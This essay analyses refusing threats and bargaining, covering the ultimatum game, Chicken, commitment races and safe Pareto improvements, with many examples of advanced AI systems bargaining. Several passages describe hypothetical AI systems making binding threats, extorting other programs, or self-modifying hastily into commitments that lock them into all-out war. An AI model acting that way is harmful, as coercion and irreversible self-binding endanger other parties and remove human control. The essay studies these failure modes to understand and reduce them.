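The argument works only if the threatener can tell in advance that she will refuse and knowing this changes what he does. A street robber usually can't tell. He stops whoever is passing, so a policy of keeping one's wallet leads to just as many robberies and more injuries. In the forum discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, one contributor says that nobody advises refusing an armed mugger, though the person who started the discussion isn't so sure.

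A threatener who can tell that his victim will refuse may still go ahead. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* replies to Yudkowsky that someone might deliberately nuke rocks, so that his other victims see no advantage in being as unresponsive as a rock. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Thomas Schelling's book, helps to explain why this could be worthwhile. Keeping a promise gives people a reason to trust the next one, but a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so nobody learns whether the threatener would have done it. To build a reputation, he needs to do something that visibly leaves him worse off, such as punishing a person who refused. Releasing the virus on a program that is sure to refuse costs the researcher $150 million. He still profits if the example persuades two other programs to pay him $100 million each when they would otherwise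 have refused.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni raises a more general doubt about refusal in bargaining between advanced AI systems. He sees no guarantee that the other party will adjust to a policy of refusal, since that party may ignore the policy for the same reason that the refuser ignores threats.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives two people $10 to divide. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. They play only once.

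In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares the game to haggling over the only used car in town. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value, and both sides gain at any price between those amounts. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the owner at most $300 of that $3,000, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

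Suppose that offers are in whole dollars and that both players care only about their own money. A causalist accepts $1 because accepting leaves her $1 richer than rejecting. An evidentialist accepts it too, because once she has seen the $1, her answer is no longer evidence about the size of the offer, as with transparent boxes. A proposer who knows that the responder follows either theory therefore offers $1 and keeps $9.

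Under policy selection, the responder's best policy is instead to reject anything below $9, provided the proposer will work out how she would respond to every offer and then make the one that is best for him. He then offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. An evidentialist who could bind herself before he made his prediction would adopt this policy. Her calculation doesn't favour an equal split, because she can get most of the money from anyone who adjusts his offer to her policy.

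Real responders reject substantial offers. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent. Yudkowsky reports that 85 per cent of proposers offer at least $4 of the $10. At the acceptance rates he gives from one study, proposers do best by offering $5. People who score highly on a test of careful reasoning are more willing to accept what they are offered, taking $4 in 92 per cent of cases and $5 in 99 per cent. A proposer who knew this would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5, so their willingness to accept $4 would cost them money.

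### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives proposers a reason to offer $5. But if a proposer believes $4.99 is fair and offers that, both get nothing. Yudkowsky instead suggests accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

Suppose there are 12 units to divide, and the responder thinks that 6 each is fair. If the proposer tries to keep 7, she accepts with a probability just under 6/7. His average is then just under 7 × 6/7, or 6. If he tries to keep 8, she accepts with a probability slightly further below 6/8, so he does a little worse again. For the $10 game, Yudkowsky suggests this formula, where q is an offer below $5:

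Probability of accepting q = (5 ÷ (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever he offered. The exponent makes his average fall slightly as his offers get worse. The table compares the results with those of the people in the study.

| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average from people | Graded policy accepts | Proposer's average from graded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
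| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

A responder who follows the graded policy averages about $3.33 when offered $4, whereas refusing outright would get her nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recommends publishing the whole schedule in advance so that the other player can work out which offer will pay him best.

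She also has to act on the result of the die roll. If the result requires her to reject $4, she is choosing between $4 and nothing, and she should take the $4 according to both EDT and CDT. An evidentialist must therefore bind herself both to roll the die and to follow the result, or a proposer who understands her will offer $1. Schwarz's objection to refusing a blackmailer also applies to her when she rejects an offer, though her policy makes such rejections less common.

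The people in the study were much harsher than the graded policy requires. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense if some responders are "doves", who accept low offers readily. Suppose most responders accept $3 in 70 per cent of cases, so that the proposer averages $4.90 from them, while doves accept it in 90 per cent of cases, giving him $6.30. If he can't tell them apart, he does better by offering $3 than $5 if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. With the formula's figure of 71 per cent, about one in 80 would be enough. Under the graded policy, responders refuse just often enough to make low offers unprofitable, which keeps their own losses small but means that a few doves can make those offers profitable again.

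Her policy is also vulnerable to a proposer who can try again. He could offer $1, which she accepts 55 per cent of the time, and offer $5 if she refuses, for an average of about $7.21. She can prevent this by treating her first rejection as final, but she may then miss a better offer from someone who has honestly changed his mind about what the deal is worth.

### Yielding in Chicken

The same method applies to threats of harm. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version below, each cell gives her payoff first and his second.

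| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| She goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

They could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves. Each would then average (5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2, which she regards as fair. If he instead commits to going straight, she should swerve according to both EDT and CDT, because −1 is better than −100. Anyone who knows she will reason this way can get 5 by making the same commitment.

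Let p be the probability that she yields to such a driver. His average is:

5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

His average payoff is below 2 if p is below about 97.1 per cent. If she yields 97 per cent of the time and they crash the other 3 per cent, losing 100 each, he averages 1.85, so he would have done better to agree to the coin toss. She averages −3.97 against him, compared with −1 if she always yielded and −100 if she never did.

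Whether this is worth it depends on how many drivers she deters. Suppose every driver would go straight against someone known to yield, and those she deters agree to the coin toss. The graded policy then leaves her better off than always yielding if it deters at least half of the drivers, while refusing outright would have to deter more than 97 per cent. Someone who is unsure how well other drivers can predict her therefore has a strong reason to prefer the graded policy.

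But it gives those drivers very little reason to behave. An aggressor who judges her policy correctly expects 1.85 from going straight, only 0.15 less than from the coin toss. If he slightly misjudges it and thinks she yields 98 per cent of the time, he expects 2.9 and goes straight. This comparison also assumes that he could have had the coin toss. If he expects that they would otherwise both swerve and get 0, he prefers the 1.85, and she would have to yield less than about 95.2 per cent of the time to discourage him.

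She must know his payoffs to do any of this. If she knows nothing about them, she can't calculate a safe probability of yielding, and the policy's advocates say she should then refuse outright. In Chicken, that means she is certain to crash with any committed driver whose payoffs she doesn't know.

### A rock marked "$9"

In one version of the ultimatum game, both players name a sum at the same time. If the two sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets the sum they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The most anyone can get against the rock is $1, by naming $1. Someone who always names $1 against the rock leaves it with $9, which is more than she could average against an exact copy of herself.

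Yudkowsky considers a robot whose code rejects all offers below $9. He recommends offering it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, so that it averages no more than $4.95. If proposers always gave in to such robots, anyone able to rewrite their own code would become one. He limits this advice to robots that somebody designed. A farmer shouldn't refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody made it barren to get more out of her.

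Experiments suggest that people make a similar distinction. They accept $2 far more often when they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. The low offer is then a fixed part of their situation, and rejecting it would not discourage anybody from making it.

The graded policy is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that an agent should never do worse than a rock. Someone who names $1 against the "$9" rock only 55 per cent of the time averages $0.55, while a rock marked "$1" would average $1. More generally, no way of choosing does best against every opponent. If an agent always names $1 against the "$9" rock, that rock does better against her than a copy of her can. If she sometimes names more, the "$1" rock does better than she does against the "$9" rock. So the argument for the graded policy depends on which opponents she is likely to meet and how they came to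 be as they are.

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve, even though it has no payoffs for her to consider. Advocates of refusing threats agree, provided that nobody rolled the boulder to make her swerve. If somebody did, they treat it as that person's threat. But this gives people a reason to disguise their threats as accidents, or to send an employee who has no authority to negotiate. The advocates can reply that her real opponent is whoever sent the employee and will profit if she gives in. This seems correct, but it helps her only if she can find out that there is such a person. If she can't, she must either yield to some disguised threats or risk her life by not swerving for ordinary boulders.

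### What counts as a threat

A responder who says "offer me at least $5, or I'll make sure we both get nothing" seems to be making a threat herself, and the forum discussion about unfair offers begins with this worry. Without her demand, the proposer would have offered $1 and kept $9. She intends to leave him worse off than that unless he complies, and doing so would cost her $1. By contrast, the proposer who suggests $1 is only making an offer. If nobody should give in to threats, he should ignore her demand and offer $1 anyway.

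One proposed criterion is that carrying out a threat must leave its maker worse off than never having made it. By this criterion, a lender who will repossess a borrower's house if she stops paying is giving a warning rather than making a threat, because taking the house is better for him than getting nothing. The same is true of the employer who would close after a union vote anyway. A borrower who refused to "give in" would lose her house. The criterion also explains why a reputation for refusing deters some people and not others, since someone who profits from doing the harm will do it whether or not the target pays.

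However, the criterion classifies some cases oddly. Repossession can be expensive, and a lender may occasionally lose more by taking a house than by forgiving the debt. He may still take it so that his other borrowers keep paying. His reminder then counts as a threat under the criterion, yet ignoring it would be just as unwise. A blackmailer can also train himself to enjoy ruining those who refuse, or hire somebody who already does, so that whoever carries out the harm loses nothing by it. Advocates of the criterion therefore add the condition that nobody acquired such preferences in order to influence the victim. To apply the criterion, she now has to know the history of the person threatening her.

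Deterrents are an even harder case. A country that promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack would probably gain nothing by retaliating once attacked, so its promise counts as a threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats both deterrence and compellence as uses of threats, the former to stop someone from acting and the latter to make him act. A policy of resisting compellence but giving in to deterrence would be hard to apply, because it is easy to redescribe one as the other. A responder who demands $5 is compelling the proposer to make a high offer, or deterring him from making a low one. An attacker could also use the argument from the rock and say that it is pointless to threaten a country known to ignore deterrents, but few people would conclude that it is rational for him to attack.

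Another contributor to the forum discussion suggests that something is a threat if its consequence is illegitimate by the standards of the wider culture. "Give me money or I'll hit you" is a threat, and "If you break into my house, I'll call the police" isn't. On this view, a responder who rejects offers below $5 is not threatening anyone, but one who rejects offers below $9 is, because she wants more than her fair share. This fits most people's judgements about all these cases. It also replaces a question about threats with one about fairness, as does the graded policy. A responder who follows that policy doesn't need to classify a demand as a threat or an offer, but she needs to know how much the other side would get from a fair agreement.

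### When the parties disagree about what is fair

In the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky takes $5 as the fair share, and he mentions the Shapley value as one justification. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what she adds across every order in which the players could join. The first to join adds nothing, because one person can't make a deal alone, and the second adds $10. Each player joins second in half the orders, so each gets $5.

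Most people find it natural to divide money equally, but utilities have no common scale. A contributor to the forum discussion imagines Alice and Bob dividing some apples. Alice suggests equal shares, and Bob objects that an apple is worth 2 units of utility to him and only 1 to her. He could double all his numbers without changing anything he would do, so they can't use the numbers to decide who is right. They might argue instead about who is hungrier or heavier, but those considerations come from outside the game.

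The graded policy limits the losses from small disagreements. If a proposer sincerely thinks $6 for himself and $4 for the responder is fair, and she thinks they should get $5 each, she rejects his offer about 17 per cent of the time, and together they average $8.32 of the $10. If he thinks $9 for himself is fair, they average only $5.52. She could reduce these losses by revising her idea of fairness each time an offer fails, but a proposer who knew this would have a reason to keep making bad offers.

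Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both capture all the available gains and give people no incentive to misreport what they want. In response, Yudkowsky accepts some waste in order to keep bargaining honest. He offers the graded policy as an informal suggestion about how agents who understand each other's reasoning might settle, and says that nobody has derived a formal solution from the principles of decision theory.

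In an earlier version of the idea, each party accepts a worse deal than the one she thinks fair, as long as the other also does worse than he would have under her fair deal. Suppose two players will get 8 each if they don't agree. She thinks the fair result is 12 each, while he thinks it is 11 for her and 13 for himself. They might settle on 10 for her and 11 for him. He gets less than the 12 she would have given him, and she gets less than the 11 he would have given her, so neither has gained by claiming more than the other thought fair. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises this by giving each player a "fair set", containing the outcomes in which he doesn't feel that others are exploiting him.

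DiGiovanni accepts that neither side has a reason to exaggerate once both have agreed to use this procedure, but he doubts that both would always agree. In his example, an AI system called Clippy is confident that another, called Friendly, would back down to avoid open conflict. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer end in disaster and may ask for more than it otherwise would, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more if Clippy joined, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

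## Rival commitments: when the threatener also refuses to yield

A policy of refusing threats protects an agent from threateners who adjust to it. But a threatener can also adopt a policy of carrying out his threats whatever his victims have committed to.

### Two commitments in one table

In the virus example, the researcher demands $100 million and can cost the trading program and himself $150 million each. Suppose each side can either commit or adapt. The program can commit to refusing every threat, or it can find out whether the researcher is bound to release the virus and pay if he is. The researcher can commit to threatening every program and releasing the virus if refused, or he can leave alone any program that is bound to refuse. If both adapt, assume that each is equally likely to back down, so the program pays half the time. Each cell gives the program's average result first and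 the researcher's second, in millions of dollars.

| | Researcher adapts | Researcher commits to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Program adapts | −50, 50 | −100, 100 |
| Program commits to refuse | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |

If the researcher is going to adapt, the program does best by committing, since it then loses nothing. The researcher likewise does best by committing if the program is going to adapt, since he then collects $100 million every time. But if each commits before learning what the other has done, the researcher releases the virus and each loses $150 million.

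The table has two stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. In one, the program refuses and the researcher leaves it alone. In the other, he threatens and it yields. People who recommend refusal have the first outcome in mind, but the payoffs don't rule out the second. The program could also commit to refusing even those threateners who have committed to ignoring refusals, but he could commit to ignoring that as well. However many commitments they add, each side still either yields or doesn't.

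What the program should do depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to his having committed. Committing costs it 150q on average and adapting costs 50 + 50q, so it should commit if q is below one half. By a similar calculation, he should commit if he puts the chance that the program has committed below 25 per cent. The program can therefore accept a greater risk that the other side has committed. That advantage almost disappears when the demand is small. If he asks for only $1 million, each side should commit only if it puts the chance that the other has committed below about a third of 1 per cent.

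A researcher who threatens a committed refuser makes no money, so in the everyday sense he hasn't exploited the refuser. But the refuser loses $50 million more than it would have by paying. If it knew that such researchers were common, it could have foreseen this.

### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when agents understand that committing first is an advantage. He focuses on "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past bullying produced their options. An evidentialist or causalist who cares only about money fits this description. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

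Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Who counts as first depends on what each agent knew about the other when it committed, not on which commitment came earlier in time. If the researcher has not yet settled on a policy when he learns that the program will refuse, the program has moved first, even if he wrote the virus years earlier.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about the others, and so before it has thought the matter through. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong when others can observe an agent's reasoning and act on it, because that agent then cannot bluff.

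Hasty commitments are dangerous even if everyone intends only to defend themselves. In his example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair bargain, and they can easily conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 tonnes of grain to divide, each values every tonne equally, and Ann has room to store only 6. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 tonnes each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have received. Ann could have had at most 6 and Ben 10, so she gets 3.75 tonnes and he gets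 6.25. If Ann is committed to the first solution and Ben to the second, they demand 11.25 tonnes between them. Each thinks the other is a bully, although both demands are fair by a standard definition.

Intelligent agents may make bad commitments even if they see this coming. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each wants to take the money one turn before the other does. Similarly, the agents would all gain by learning more before they committed, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

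Kokotajlo also considers the objection that damaging fights and successful threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that software can bind itself, and prove that it has done so, far more easily than a person can. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet anyone who would remember that they had given in. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and she was lucky that she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to follow policy selection from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes his claims as weakly held.

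### Why a shared decision theory doesn't settle the matter

The decision theories discussed so far don't by themselves settle which side should yield, because what they recommend to each side depends on its beliefs about the other. Under FDT, the program should refuse if the researcher's choice depends on what the program's decision procedure would do. If he committed without considering how any particular program decides, his threat doesn't depend on that procedure, and FDT recommends paying him. A program that can't tell which kind of researcher it will meet has to estimate how likely each kind is.

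DiGiovanni thinks that people who expect advanced AI systems to avoid such conflicts often mistake a bargaining problem for a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each can commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Programs that can read each other's code can do this even if they follow CDT. In bargaining, several outcomes are better for both sides than a fight, but the sides disagree about which to choose. Greater intelligence helps agents carry out an agreement they both want, but it may also help each hold out for a larger share.

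As DiGiovanni points out, a gamble can be worth taking even though it sometimes ends in a result that everyone regrets. Committing is such a gamble, because everyone regrets a fight once it has happened. If the program and the researcher each think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other has committed, the program expects to lose $30 million by committing and $60 million by adapting. The researcher expects to gain $50 million by committing and $40 million by adapting. Given what they believe, both are right to commit, and when both do, they lose $300 million between them.

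According to DiGiovanni, a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones solves the problem only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that the other side will find out about the policy and respond in whatever way is best for itself. But the fair-minded agent doesn't adjust its own demand to what the other side has decided, because that would open it to bullying. The other side may have reasoned the same way and committed to a larger demand.

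The other assumption is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will decide in the same way, so if one is fair, the others will be too. DiGiovanni finds this implausible even if they all accept the same decision theory. They may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different computational shortcuts. They will also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and what works well against one group may fail against another. He still expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since more agents will accept fair demands than greedy ones, but he thinks the usual arguments for expecting this are overconfident.

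Policy selection doesn't remove the difficulty either, though it helps with one kind of mistake. An agent that committed too early because it didn't know of a reasonable way to divide the gains can ask what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. But DiGiovanni observes that if two agents both refuse to let their demands depend on what they learn about each other, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each should then go straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and they may not start with the same beliefs.

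A defender of policy selection can correctly say that an agent of this kind never has to fear information, because it can learn everything about the researcher and still respond as it planned. But the plan has to specify which discoveries will change the response. If the program plans to pay researchers who have truly bound themselves, it gives researchers a reason to bind themselves. If it plans to refuse them as well, it will lose $150 million to each one who committed himself without considering how it would respond. It has to choose between these plans using the beliefs it had before it learned about the researcher.

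The agent could delay choosing a policy until it knew more about researchers in general. But it might learn that most of them had already committed to not yielding, in which case it would prefer a policy of paying. So it also needs a rule for when to stop learning, and different starting beliefs will support different rules.

### Whether refusal has an advantage

Refusal might still win because both sides naturally expect it. If nobody makes threats, everyone keeps what they have, and both sides can recognise that outcome without first settling how much the victim will pay. Two agents who couldn't communicate might therefore both expect the program to refuse and the researcher to leave it alone.

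This is a fairly good reason to expect refusal, but it has limits. The parties must agree about what counts as a threat, which people dispute even in simple cases. Also, someone choosing between a convention of refusing and one of paying, before knowing whether she would be the target or the threatener, would average zero under either. No money changes hands if targets refuse, and if they pay, she loses $100 million as the target but gains it as the threatener. Refusal is better only because making threats uses up resources and threateners sometimes make mistakes. Someone who already knows that she will usually be the stronger party has less reason to accept refusal as the convention.

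Threateners who keep meeting refusers also lose money, but whether they die out depends on where the populations start. Suppose there are large populations of programs and researchers, and agents in each gradually copy whichever choice is earning more. Given the payoffs in the table, if more than a quarter of the programs initially refuse and fewer than half of the researchers threaten everyone, refusal spreads and the threats stop. If fewer than a quarter refuse and more than half of the researchers threaten everyone, payment spreads instead, because each refuser loses $150 million to a committed researcher while a program that adapts loses only $100 million.

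Selection also depends on what others can see. DiGiovanni argues that it favours agents whom others treat better after observing them, rather than agents who do what would have helped them if others had been watching. A program gains nothing by refusing a researcher who never looked at its policy.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. On this view, an agent can think about everything else for as long as it likes, provided it commits before studying the other side closely enough to discover what that side has committed to. Both sides will then commit without knowing the other's commitment, so each has an incentive to pick a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

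The post also proposes a way of keeping small disagreements small. Suppose two agents have to divide a pie and each commits to taking 51 per cent. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The extra penalty is there because an agent that lost only its excess above 49 per cent would risk nothing by asking for 70. The penalties feed on each other, and the two agents end up with 47 per cent each:

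49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47

They waste 6 per cent of the pie, which is a tolerable loss from a disagreement. The same rule wastes much more when the demands are further apart. If each side demands 60 per cent and destroys whatever the other takes above 40, each ends up with 20 per cent, and if each demands two thirds, nothing is left. The proposal therefore works best for agents who already nearly agree about what is fair.

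Two later updates to the post are less confident. The first gives this solution a 75 per cent chance of working, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately, and so learn what it was trying not to know. The second, a few days later, withdraws the claim that resisting threats is easy, because of an exchange with a commenter about opponents who have made themselves as unyielding as a rock. The commenter argued that refusing such an opponent punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. If people often hid their greed by turning themselves into rocks, others would learn to suspect every rock they met.

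An agent could still make one exception and yield to those who became unyielding without considering whether it would yield. Their decision didn't depend on the exception, so making it wouldn't seem to encourage them. But then an agent that commits hastily and in ignorance gets what it wants, which is how a commitment race starts. The commenter's argument avoids this only if refusal can influence agents who never thought about the refuser. The post allows that refusal might do so if both sides share some simple patterns of reasoning, but it no longer expresses much confidence that the races end fairly.

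DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), instead tries to make the collision less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. They don't have to agree about what is fair, and neither side gains bargaining power. For example, the program and the researcher might agree that if he would otherwise have released the virus, he will release a milder one that costs each of them $110 million.

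This agreement helps only if both sides keep making the same demands as before. If they recalculate, the program should commit whenever it thinks the chance that he has committed is below 83 per cent, up from 50. His limit rises from 25 per cent to 31. Fights would then cost less but happen more often. The change counts as safe only if each side keeps acting as though a fight would still cost $150 million and can verify that the other is doing the same. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that agents will adopt such agreements by default, since AI systems or the people directing them might already have locked in commitments that rule the agreements out.

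### When the two choices are correlated

Everything so far applies to both causalists and evidentialists, because it treats the other side's choice as independent of one's own. An evidentialist may evaluate the options in the table differently if she thinks the two choices are correlated. *Acausal trade* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who reason alike and can't communicate. An evidentialist who takes her own cooperation as good evidence of the other player's has a reason to cooperate in this game, while a causalist defects.

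Suppose the threatener is also a program, similar in design to its target, and that the two have to choose at the same time whether to commit. Let a be the probability that the threatener commits if the target does, and b the probability that it commits if the target adapts. In millions of dollars, an evidentialist target compares:

Expected loss from committing to refuse: 150a

Expected loss from adapting: 100b + 50(1 − b) = 50 + 50b

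If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, committing costs an evidentialist target $90 million on average and adapting costs $60 million, so it adapts. A causalist target uses the same probability for committing and adapting. If it thinks it is equally likely to do either, that probability is 0.4. Committing then costs $60 million on average and adapting costs $70 million, so it commits.

Believing that the threatener reasons as it does therefore makes the evidentialist less willing to refuse, because its own stubbornness is evidence that the threatener is stubborn too. A threatener that follows EDT and uses the same two probabilities also adapts, because it expects to lose $50 million if it commits and gain $40 million if it adapts. Two such evidentialists avoid the disaster, but the target still pays half the time. The correlation makes both less aggressive, which helps the threatener because it is the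 one demanding money.

Correlation strengthens the case for refusing only if a target's refusal is evidence that the threatener will back down. This holds when the threatener predicts his targets and adjusts to them, as the researcher originally did. It might also hold because of the other targets. An evidentialist program's refusal is evidence that similar programs also refuse, and a researcher who had correctly estimated that more than a quarter of all programs would refuse would not have committed to threatening them all. So the program's refusal could be evidence that he has not made this commitment, even if he has never studied the program and reasons nothing like it.

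DiGiovanni doubts that agents in serious conflicts are often correlated strongly enough for this to matter. Part of his reason is the tickle defence. Suppose someone is tempted to cheat a friend, and seriously considering it makes her face look untrustworthy. She already knows she has considered it, so going ahead gives her no further evidence about how she looks. A program that understands why it is inclined to refuse may likewise find that refusing adds no evidence about the threatener.

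He also points out that an agent confident that the other side will give in has an incentive to break the correlation. If the threatener knows that an evidentialist target will adapt because the target believes they think alike, the threatener gains by deciding in some other way and committing. The target can rely on the correlation only if it has reason to think the threatener hasn't done this.

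The correlation matters only while the target is uncertain about the threatener's choice. Once the target has verified that the threatener is bound to carry out the threat, a and b are both 1, and EDT recommends paying, just as it did after the researcher's message arrived.
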